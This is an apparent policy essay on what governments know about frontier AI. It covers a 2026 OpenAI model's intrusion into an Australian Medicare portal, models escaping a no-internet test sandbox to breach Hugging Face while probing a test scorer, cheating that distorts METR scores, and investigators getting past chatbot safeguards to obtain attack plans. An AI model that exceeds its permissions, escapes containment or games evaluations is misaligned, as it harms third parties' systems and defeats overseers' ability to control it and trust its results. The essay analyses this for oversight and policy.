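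The claim that governments cannot know what AI systems can do is much more convincing when nobody knows the facts than when a company has kept them to itself. Much of what alarmed governments in 2026 was information that companies had but did not share.

### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release, without the full safeguards of its public products. One of the model's tasks was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model was supposed to use published statistics, according to the company's statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

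Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from government emails and text messages. The model tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June (18 June in the United States), it broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It ran commands on the server and took statistics and internal files. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model reached any patient's records.

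On that day, neither the Australian government nor OpenAI knew about the intrusion. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that the government's systems had failed to detect it. OpenAI had a record of what its model had done, but apparently nobody at the company had read it.

OpenAI found the record in August while reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs after a different intrusion, at the company Hugging Face. The review involved 50 petabytes of data, and an AI system flagged material for people to examine (The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*). By 12 August the company's security team had documented the Medicare breach, which Australia still did not know about. Early in September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, and did not mention the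 breach. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later testified that Altman had not known about it, although other people at OpenAI had (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*). A government that asks the head of a company directly may therefore still not find out what the company knows.

OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. The company wrote that one of its models had found a way to run instructions on the server without a password, and offered a briefing. It added that it had no evidence the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and access keys. But OpenAI's later public statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Security staff would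 want to know immediately if credentials had been accessed, but Services Australia began its investigation with a reassurance that OpenAI later contradicted.

The agency's staff checked that inbox once a day. They saw the email on the afternoon of 11 September and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Services Australia did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which relies on the Guardian's reporting. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September.

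By the time Kwon appeared before a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, both sides knew the main events. He apologised and called the company's response "not good enough" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). But OpenAI knew much more than the parliamentarians questioning it. It was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). Services Australia could examine its own server but had to ask OpenAI what task the model had been working on and which safeguards were missing.

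Parliament also had to seek information from its own government. Much of this timeline is public only because Senator Fatima Payman requested the documents and a minister tabled almost 100 pages of them in late November. The government also commissioned a rapid review, then published the review's recommendations but not its findings (Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026)).

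### Whether OpenAI had a duty to report

OpenAI does not seem to have had a legal duty to tell Australia on any of these dates. At the October hearing, OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that notifying the authorities was at their discretion. The News International's *OpenAI admits 'not good enough' response to Australia government hacks* quotes Kwon's testimony that OpenAI had been trying to find a standard for "our voluntary actions". HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the breach broke no current law, and that the Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

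The closest thing to a relevant duty was in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The state's frontier-model law, SB 53, requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers several kinds of event, including a loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The Medicare breach injured nobody. A few hours after OpenAI sent its email, Pho reported that the law did not cover the intrusion at Hugging Face either (*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026).

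If California's *SB 53* had applied, OpenAI would have had to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services by 27 August, two weeks before it wrote to Services Australia. State officials may pass such reports to the legislature, the governor, the US federal government and state agencies, but the law exempts the reports from public-records requests, so the Australian government might have heard nothing.

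### Where the time went

Services Australia asked OpenAI its first question 96 days after the breach. For about 55 of those days, OpenAI had the evidence but had not looked at it. For the next 29, people at OpenAI knew about the breach but the government did not. After the email arrived, Services Australia took another 12 days to ask its question.

Only the 29 days fit the usual picture of a company that knows something and a government that doesn't. Requiring companies to report incidents promptly on discovery could have removed most of those days, but not the 55 days before discovery. It might even make such periods longer, since a company that must report whatever it finds has a reason not to look hard. A duty to monitor models during training would address that problem, and OpenAI asked California to add one to SB 53 in August (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its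 AI safety laws*). Monitoring seems to help. After OpenAI set up real-time alarms for unauthorised internet activity, it told the state government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

The government was responsible for the last 12 days. Even when a company discloses something, a government may not be ready to act on it. In 2024 Australia's national auditor had rated Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to Information Age's *Govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*.

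Australia has since announced that it will make incident reporting mandatory, and it will have to decide when a company counts as knowing that an incident has occurred. In October OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, promised that the company would alert Singapore's government immediately once it was "confident" that an incident had occurred, but he committed to no deadline. He fairly noted that some governments want a thorough analysis and others want to hear at once, but without a deadline the company decides how confident it must be before it reports.

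### Models that only their developers use

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, could hack. The test environment should have had no internet access, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages and used it to get online. They then combined further flaws with credentials to get into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, looking for information that would help them pass the test, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026). Hugging Face discovered the intrusion by itself. METR, which investigated afterwards, thought the models were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

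Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. So even a company with good security may detect a break-in without being able to tell that the intruder is an AI model, or whose model it is.

In both cases the models were running inside OpenAI, and some of them had never been released. Models used only inside a company are the hardest for a government to learn about. Once a developer releases a model, customers, academics and rival companies test it, and a government can learn a lot by reading what they publish or by buying a subscription. Before release, outsiders see only what the developer shows them. An unreleased model may also be more capable than anything on sale, and have fewer safeguards, because the developer is still finding out what it can do.

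The delay between internal use and release matters more when progress is fast. If time horizons double every four months and a company uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, a government that looks only at released models is always one doubling behind the company.

SB 53 does cover some internal use. Large developers must regularly send the state their own assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The state receives these assessments confidentially. They can show that a company has thought about the risk, but they wouldn't necessarily reveal that a model had broken into a health portal.

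Anthropic has had similar incidents, in which its models left their test environments and got into the systems of three outside organisations. The company then reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and told the Australian inquiry that it had found no breaches of Australian government systems. This may well be true, but the parliamentarians had to rely on Anthropic's own account.

### When measurement fails

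Developers cannot disclose what they do not know themselves. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and got 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. A model cheats when it gets the test to record a success without doing the task as intended, for example by finding the expected answer in a file.

Suppose a model attempts a task six times, succeeding honestly twice, failing twice and cheating twice. Its success rate is 33% if the testers count cheating as failure, 50% if they leave those attempts out, and 67% if they count cheating as success. METR's curve can turn differences like these into much larger differences in the horizon. The 50% horizon is e^(*a*/*b*), where *b* measures how quickly a model's chances fall as tasks get longer. If they fall slowly, with *b* at 0.5, raising *a* by 1 multiplies the horizon by e², or about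 seven.

The highest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 24 times the lowest. At one doubling every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. The two higher figures are also far above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurement.

It is not obvious which figure is right. Counting cheating as failure understates what the model can do if it could have solved the task without cheating, but counting it as success credits the model with work it never did. An official worried about hacking might care more about the cheating than about the task, since getting around a test's scoring is a relevant skill. OpenAI could hand over every document it has about the model without settling the question, because part of the disagreement is about what "can do" should mean.

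Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so even a carefully scored result may not show what they would do in ordinary use.

Experts have also been poor at predicting AI results. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts gave it 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. That result alone would be weak evidence, since events with an 8.6% chance happen about one time in twelve, but the same forecasters also underestimated progress on several other tests. In 2026 the institute concluded that the median expert was still substantially underestimating AI progress.

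Experts have also overestimated AI. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Hospitals still employ many radiologists. Although recent forecasts of AI test scores have been too low, forecasts of practical effects may not be.

Developers share much of this ignorance. They see their next model's results before anyone else, which puts them some months ahead, but what their models did at Hugging Face surprised them too.

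### The argument that disclosure stops helping

Rost believes the problem will get worse. When someone withholds the method behind a program like COMPAS, disclosure restores oversight because outsiders could understand the method. With a more capable system, outsiders may have everything, including the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and training records, and still be unable to predict what it would do, because the model can adjust its behaviour when someone evaluates it. In Rost's most extreme case, the AI is part of the oversight process, and disclosure does not help much because the people reading the documents depend on the kind of system they are supposed to be checking.

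In OpenAI's August review, people examined material that an AI had flagged, because nobody could read all 50 petabytes of data. A regulator that received the same data would also need an AI to filter it, perhaps a model from one of the companies it regulates.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that delegation works only if the people who delegate can check and replace their agent. If an AI agent understands its overseers far better than they understand it, the relationship may reverse. Courts, auditors and legislatures normally provide separate checks, so one can catch what another misses. But they all depend on someone being able to evaluate the system, and if no one can, all of these checks weaken at once.

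The theory concerns a hypothetical superintelligence with authority over people, whereas the Medicare case involved a research agent looking up spending on skin medicines. For existing systems, Rost offers the claim about disclosure as a hypothesis and says what would count against it, such as a highly capable system whose opacity is the ordinary kind that disclosure can fix. The Medicare case comes close to such a counterexample. A frontier developer's unreleased model broke into a government server, and an email would have given Australia the information it lacked. Kwon called the Australian breaches "not super sophisticated", and Services Australia's staff confirmed the vulnerability within four days of reading about it, so disclosure would have worked well if it had come sooner.

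### Bounds and warning signs

A more general reply is that a regulator needs bounds and warning signs, not a full understanding of the system. A bound, such as running the system on a computer with no network connection, limits the harm it can do even if it turns out to be more capable than anyone expected. A warning sign is an observable event that should prompt the regulator to look more closely, such as a model sending commands to a server it has no reason to contact.

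Regulators already rely on both. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being as capable as the engineers they inspect. The FDA lets makers of some AI medical devices specify in advance which changes they may make and what would trigger a new review, so the agency does not have to study every update. Rost objects that nobody can count a model's capabilities like centrifuges. But an inspector can count a model's connections to outside servers, and in the Medicare case that would probably have been enough.

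Bounds also make uncertain measurements more useful. Suppose a law imposed extra duties on models with a time horizon above eight hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would exceed that threshold on all three of METR's figures, so the regulator could ignore the dispute about cheating. If the threshold were 40 hours, whether the law covered the model would depend on how that dispute was resolved. Lawmakers can't always choose a threshold that avoids the uncertainty, but they can at least ask how large it is before setting one. They could also treat frequent cheating as a warning sign in its own right.

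The philosopher Joseph Raz offers some support for this approach. As Rost explains, Raz thought that people could have good reason to follow an authority whose reasoning they did not understand, if its track record showed that following it helped them do what they already had reason to do. A regulator could likewise judge a developer by how often its models had escaped their test environments. Raz's condition was that people can assess the record for themselves. They can assess break-ins, which leave traces on somebody else's server. Detecting that a model has given officials slightly bad advice for years is much harder, and a track record provides little evidence about a catastrophe that has never happened.

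The Hugging Face intrusion is the best evidence against relying on bounds. OpenAI ran its models in an environment with no internet access, but they got out through a flaw that nobody knew about. A bound of this kind works only if the model cannot find a way around it, so relying on one still means making a claim about what the model can do. Cutting the network cable would have been a stronger bound than software that filters traffic, but would have made some useful tests impossible.

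A regulator therefore needs to know less about how a model works than Rost's argument suggests, but it cannot simply accept a developer's assurance that the bounds will hold. The best way to check is to have skilled people who do not work for the developer try to break the bounds.

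## Public bodies that test AI models for governments

The second half of premise 3 is about public agencies. Even if developers tell lawmakers too little, the state might find out for itself what AI systems can do, as it does with cars. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests them with dummies, publishes the results and sets safety standards, as the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* pointed out in November 2026. For AI models, Britain has the AI Security Institute, the United States has the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the European Union has the European Commission's AI Office. None of them yet does everything that the car regulator does.

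| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISSI (United States) | EU AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal power over developers | None | None | Can demand documents and access, order changes and impose fines through the Commission |
| Budget | About $80 million a year | $10 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Small, with no permanent director since summer 2026 | About 125, with 36 in the evaluation unit |
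| Access before release | When developers agree | When developers agree | The Commission claims powers from the testing phase, but some legislators disagree |
| Publication | Selected results and its testing software | Stopped in June 2026 | Announces information requests, but not who received them or what they replied |

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government exempted its institute from normal civil service pay limits so that it could compete with developers for staff. In 2025 the institute advertised pay of up to £145,000 a year for its most senior researchers. About half of that was an allowance for technical skills, added to an ordinary civil service salary. OpenAI and Anthropic pay much more, but the institute has still hired people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

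Money helps less with getting access to models. No British law requires developers to let the institute test what they build. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed in principle that governments could test their models before release, and several have since allowed it. Developers benefit because the institute can draw on the security services' knowledge of weapons and hacking, and because a successful government test is good publicity. But the company chooses which model to hand over and for how long, and it can end the arrangement, so an institute that wants to keep its access has some reason to be tactful about what it publishes.

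In April 2026 the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from general release. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's computer network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average.

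With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, so the model might finish rarely or more than half the time. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The result is good evidence that the model can take over a small, badly defended network, but much weaker evidence that it could take over a major bank's.

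The number of steps completed is a better early warning than the number of completed attacks. Suppose all 32 steps were equally hard and independent. A model with probability *q* of completing each step would then finish the attack with probability *q*³². That is about 3% if *q* is 90%, 27% if *q* is 96%, and 72% if *q* is 99%. Real steps differ in difficulty, but a tester who looked only at completed attacks could still think a model harmless until shortly before it became dangerous. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, similarly told the Associated Press that testers who check only whether an AI agent booked the right flight will miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

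The Mythos test is probably the best evidence against premise 3. Anthropic had announced that the model was unusually good at hacking, but companies have a commercial reason to make their products sound formidable. Within weeks, a government body had run its own test of the model, which the public could not use, and published the results. However, the results matched what Anthropic had already announced, so the episode does not show whether a developer would keep giving voluntary access after a finding it badly wanted to keep quiet.

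### The American centre and the White House

CAISI does similar work on about one-eighth of the British body's budget. Its scientists examine unreleased models from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) compares CAISI's $10 million a year with the $2.1 billion the FDA spends on overseeing drugs. The comparison is a little unfair, since the FDA oversees thousands of medicines and there are only a few frontier developers, but CAISI has to compete with those developers for staff.

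It has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 a former Anthropic researcher took over, and the White House pushed him out within days. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Arvind Raman, who runs the Commerce Department office that oversees the centre, has been acting director since.

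In June several officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order. The centre kept testing models and working with other agencies. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press found that the centre was still not publishing them.

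A detailed account of how a model breaks into a network could help somebody do it, which is a good reason for some secrecy. But the British institute published the Mythos result without giving attackers instructions, so this risk does not justify withholding all reports.

In October CNA, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices.

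Critics think this takes away the centre's independence. They worry that political staff could alter or suppress findings that would embarrass the technology industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, sees a wider effort to treat model safety as a national security issue, which would leave decisions to the president's discretion, keep them secret and give less weight to privacy and civil rights.

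Others think, reasonably, that the move could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. A finding that a model can attack power stations is of little use if the head of the Commerce Department office that holds it has no say in how the government responds. The British institute also belongs to a government department and answers to a minister, so closeness to politicians does not by itself ruin a testing body.

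Both sides could be right, because moving CAISSI may well improve what the president knows about AI while Congress and the public learn less. The order of events counts somewhat against the optimists. The centre stopped issuing public reports in June, four months before the reported plan to move its leaders, and Cairncross, who helped to stop the reports, is one of the two people the leaders would answer to.

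A bill in Congress would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year for it until 2032. The House science committee voted unanimously in June for the bill, which was written by Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Obernolte called that sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. Kratsios agreed at a hearing in July that the centre needed more resources, partly to recruit experts (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). If the bill is not law when the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

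A statute would make CAISSI harder to abolish but might not make it independent. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions will greatly weaken neutral technical oversight by federal agencies. According to Kornbluh, one of these decisions lets the president dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. The federation would rather have the government accredit private auditors and assign them to developers. Congress could also require CAISSI to send its findings to the relevant committees, in confidence where necessary. That would make it harder to suppress a finding unnoticed, though it would not protect the director's job.

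### From a test to a Senate hearing

Congress can also learn about AI models by having its own staff test them. Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, how people could use commercial AI tools to cause harm. In spring 2026, GAO investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the developers (FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026)).

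The investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a bombing scenario and the other two to a scenario about an attack on the electricity grid. All four at some point refused requests, removed information or suspended an account. The investigators got past these safeguards and obtained usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours of testing, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). They then checked the resulting plans by doing research, visiting sites and consulting experts, and judged them largely viable.

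The GAO ran only one test per chatbot, so it could not say which company had the best safeguards, and it agreed with Anthropic that the results had no statistical significance. This matters less for the main finding, because one success is enough to show that somebody can get past a safeguard. Anthropic's more serious objection was that the tests did not show whether a chatbot helps an attacker more than an ordinary internet search does. To find out, the GAO would have had to give some investigators a chatbot and others only a search engine, then compare their plans. It accepted that such a comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work (IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026)). OpenAI complained that the report did not always separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what the investigators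 had added.

The GAO dated its report 16 October and released it on 18 November. Hassan, the incoming chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, announced that one of the committee's first hearings in the new Congress would examine AI risks to homeland security. She also called for stronger safeguards before companies release models, and for companies to report illegal activity to the police.

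The finding reached a legislator with the power to act on it because she had asked for it. CAISI may know far more about these models than the GAO does, but senators cannot base a hearing on results they have not seen.

The finding was also out of date when it came out. Any hearing in January would take place at least seven months after the tests. OpenAI says that it repeated the requests behind 325 of ChatGPT's responses with its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often, though the GAO did not verify this. A senator who wanted to use the report to argue for a law would have to show that newer models still have the problem. The GAO could help by repeating the tests every few months, which should be fairly cheap now that it has a method.

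The tests also show how much a government can learn without developers' help or any legal power over them. The GAO needed only user accounts and skilled investigators. This approach doesn't work for models that a company uses only internally.

### The European Union's legal powers

The AI Office can compel developers to cooperate. Since 2 August 2026, it has had three powers over providers of general-purpose models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers as steps in a sequence. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the office can demand technical documentation, test reports and other information. If the answers are insufficient, or if a panel of independent scientists warns of a serious risk, Article 92 allows the office to evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. The provider must then give access, including to source code if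 asked. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the provider to comply with the law or reduce a risk, and in the most extreme case to restrict the model, or withdraw or recall it from the European market.

Before the second or third step, the office may hold a formal dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm), the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a ceiling of 1% for refusing information or access, but Article 101 sets the same 3% limit for those refusals, as the law-firm briefing on Mondaq says.

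The office sent its first information requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The earlier date is much more likely, because Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, discussed the requests in an interview that Euractiv published on 26 August. The later date falls on the weekend when she posted about them on LinkedIn.

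According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, some of the most advanced developers had to tell the European Commission how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing their models. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. It sent copyright questions to more than 30 companies, mostly because they had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal enquiries.

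These are sensible questions, but they fall short of testing what a model can do. They are also gentler than the law allows. The office headed each request "Simple request for information", and Euractiv reports that a company that does not answer receives a second request before it risks a fine. The Commission still prefers informal talks with developers, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues", and says it may use its formal powers if these are not enough (European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026)). Four months is too short to judge whether the Commission is being patient or timid. When the EU began enforcing its law on large online platforms in 2023, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months but fined nobody in the first year.

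The office is also short of people. It employs about 125, but its evaluation unit had only 36 when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). That unit and the one for regulation and compliance had 71 people between them, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts across the two in 2027 (Politis, *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, 2026). The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). But legal access to a model is of little use without enough people who know how to use it, and Christoph notes that very few independent evaluators anywhere can assess frontier models.

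The Commission may also have political reasons to hesitate before using its powers. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price" (Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). An EU official told AFP anonymously that the bloc might think twice before using its full powers against American firms, given how much Europe depends on their technology (The New Indian Express).

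### Why Brussels waited for Mythos

The British institute published its results on Mythos in April 2026, but the EU took months to test the model, which could threaten European banks. The New Indian Express links the delay to American export-control orders, which forbid a company to supply certain products or technology abroad without the government's permission. In June, the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic, after a dispute involving the company's models and the Pentagon. That dispute therefore seems to have contributed to the EU's delay.

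European law could not have settled the matter. Until August the AI Office could only ask for access. Its new powers let it demand access, but American law might forbid Anthropic to grant it. A company in that position would have to choose between a European fine and breaking the law of the country where it has its headquarters and most of its staff, and it would very probably follow American law. The same EU official conceded that the problem could arise again.

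A democracy may be able to test frontier models without hosting a frontier developer. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but that gives Britain no control over Anthropic, and the British institute tested Mythos anyway. Britain had a skilled team that Anthropic was willing to work with, and it got access before the June restrictions. But Anthropic or a foreign government could have ended that access. Of the three, only the United States can be sure of reaching these developers under its own law, and it has chosen to rely on voluntary testing.

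If a provider will not let the AI Office evaluate a model, the Commission can put pressure on it by trying to keep the model off the European market, and it needs nobody's permission to do so. This would protect Europeans from some risks, but they would lose whatever the model could do for them. It would not protect them from a model that its developer never meant to sell in Europe, and the model that got into Australia's Medicare portal was not on sale anywhere.

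Lawyers and politicians disagree about whether the AI Act covers such cases. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the law, argue that current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. The Commission replies that it can act against a provider from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. On that reading, it could act once a model had attacked a European company, which might be too late to prevent harm to the company. Benifei also wants Europe to build its own chips, cloud services and publicly funded AI laboratory, and to work with countries such as Canada. A European laboratory would give officials direct experience of training advanced models, but they would still need the US government's permission to examine American models.

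### Choosing, checking and replacing the testers

On the account given earlier, delegation stays democratic if a legislature can choose competent agents, check their work and replace them. Britain does best at choosing competent agents. Parliament can partly check the AI Security Institute's work, because the institute publishes some results and anyone can inspect its testing software, but MPs cannot tell what it has left out. Parliament could also replace the institute, but any replacement would still need developers' consent to test their models unless Parliament passed a law to change that.

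CAISI has capable scientists, but it lost two directors in 2026, and Congress cannot check findings it does not receive. Congress can replace the centre or rewrite its duties, as Obernolte's bill would do, if the president signs the bill or enough members vote to override his veto.

The AI Office is still recruiting the experts it needs. The Commission says the AI Act has already forced companies to hand over information, but its spokesman declined to give details, so outsiders cannot judge how well the office has used it. The European Parliament can question the Commission about this, but it can directly remove those in charge only by dismissing the entire Commission with a two-thirds vote, which it is unlikely to do over the work of a 36-person unit.

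For Congress, the GAO comes closest to meeting all three conditions. It works for the legislature, takes requests from its members and publishes enough about its methods for companies to dispute the results. But its investigators tested only publicly available chatbots.

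## How fear of falling behind delays regulation

A government that can test AI models may still decide not to regulate them. According to premise 4, lawmakers postpone rules because they fear their country will fall behind. Politicians do cite this fear, but they mean several things by it, and most of the delays also have other causes.

### Four fears

The best-known fear is that a rival state will get the most powerful AI first and gain a military or economic advantage from it. For American politicians, the rival is nearly always China. Representative Andy Barr, a Republican, told the news outlet NOTUS that AI was "a national security issue, and a China issue". This fear would ease if China adopted equally strict rules and Americans could check that it followed them.

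A government may also fear that companies and investors will move to a country with laxer rules, which may well be an ally. Britain could lose an AI laboratory to France without becoming weaker against China. An agreement among the countries competing for investment would relieve this fear, even if China did not join.

Rules might also slow the use of AI, so that patients wait longer for better diagnoses and firms are less productive than they could be. A country would bear this loss even if every other country were just as slow. Officials often combine this concern with the fear of losing a strategic race. Enow's *The 30-Day problem* describes a Pentagon directive of January 2026 that requires the armed forces to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. The directive reflects a worry that authoritarian governments can adopt AI faster because they need no parliamentary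 debate or judicial review.

Lawmakers may also fear writing rules that turn out to be wrong. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the EU "scrambled" in 2023 to make the draft cover generative models. This fear differs from the fear of falling behind, since a government with no rivals would have it too. Whether it justifies waiting depends on how much harm waiting would do.

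### A game between two governments

A simple game shows when fear of a rival is a good reason not to regulate. Suppose two governments each decide whether to regulate frontier AI without knowing what the other will do. If both regulate, each gets a payoff of 3. If neither does, each gets 1, because both bear the risks of an unrestrained race. If only one regulates, it gets 0, and the other could get 4 or 2, depending on what one believes about AI.

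| Own choice | If the other regulates | If the other abstains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulate | 3 | 0 |
| Abstain | 4 or 2 | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that the other government regulates. Regulating is then worth 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p* on average. If a government that abstains alone gets 4, abstaining is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*. This is always 1 more than regulating, so each government abstains whatever it expects the other to do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both governments end up with 1 when they would each have got 3 if both had regulated.

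If the lone abstainer gets 2, abstaining is worth 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*. Regulating is better when 3*p* exceeds 1 + *p*, so *p* must be above 50%. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each run after a hare if they doubt that the others will stay. In this version, each government wants to regulate if it is confident enough that the other will too, and neither wants to exploit the other's restraint.

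A government is in the prisoner's dilemma if it believes that the first country to build much more capable AI will gain a lasting advantage, and that its developers can get there safely without rules. It is in the stag hunt if it thinks that rivals would soon copy any lead, or that an unregulated developer might well lose control of its own system. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) challenges the belief that racing is safe. It builds on a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which safety depends partly on being able to hold back when tests show that the next system would be dangerous. Such tests are of little use if a race makes it impossible to stop. A race also leaves less time for safety research, so a government that chooses to race is relying on the technical problem being fairly easy.

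The result also depends on the payoff of 0 for regulating alone. That payoff would be realistic for a ban on training large models, but a duty to report accidents might require only a few extra staff at each developer. Suppose that, under a reporting rule, the lone regulator gets 1.5 and the lone abstainer 2. Regulating is then worth 1.5 + 1.5*p* and abstaining 1 + *p*, so regulating is better whatever the other government does. A government that is reasonably afraid to impose a ban could therefore have no good reason to fear a reporting rule.

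Governments can also see each other's laws and change their own in response. Suppose they play the prisoner's dilemma every year, and each will drop its rules for good if the other does. A government that drops its rules gains 1 this year (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later year (1 instead of 3). Keeping the rules is worthwhile if it values each year at least a third as much as the year before. But a government that expects the race to end soon with a single winner expects few later years in which to bear that loss. Cooperation is therefore harder when governments believe AI will give somebody a decisive and permanent lead than it is in ordinary rivalry.

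### When information makes a race more dangerous

Better-informed governments might not regulate AI more, even though the argument against steering AI treats ignorance as the obstacle. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) supports this doubt with a model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so cutting safety helps a team to win. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

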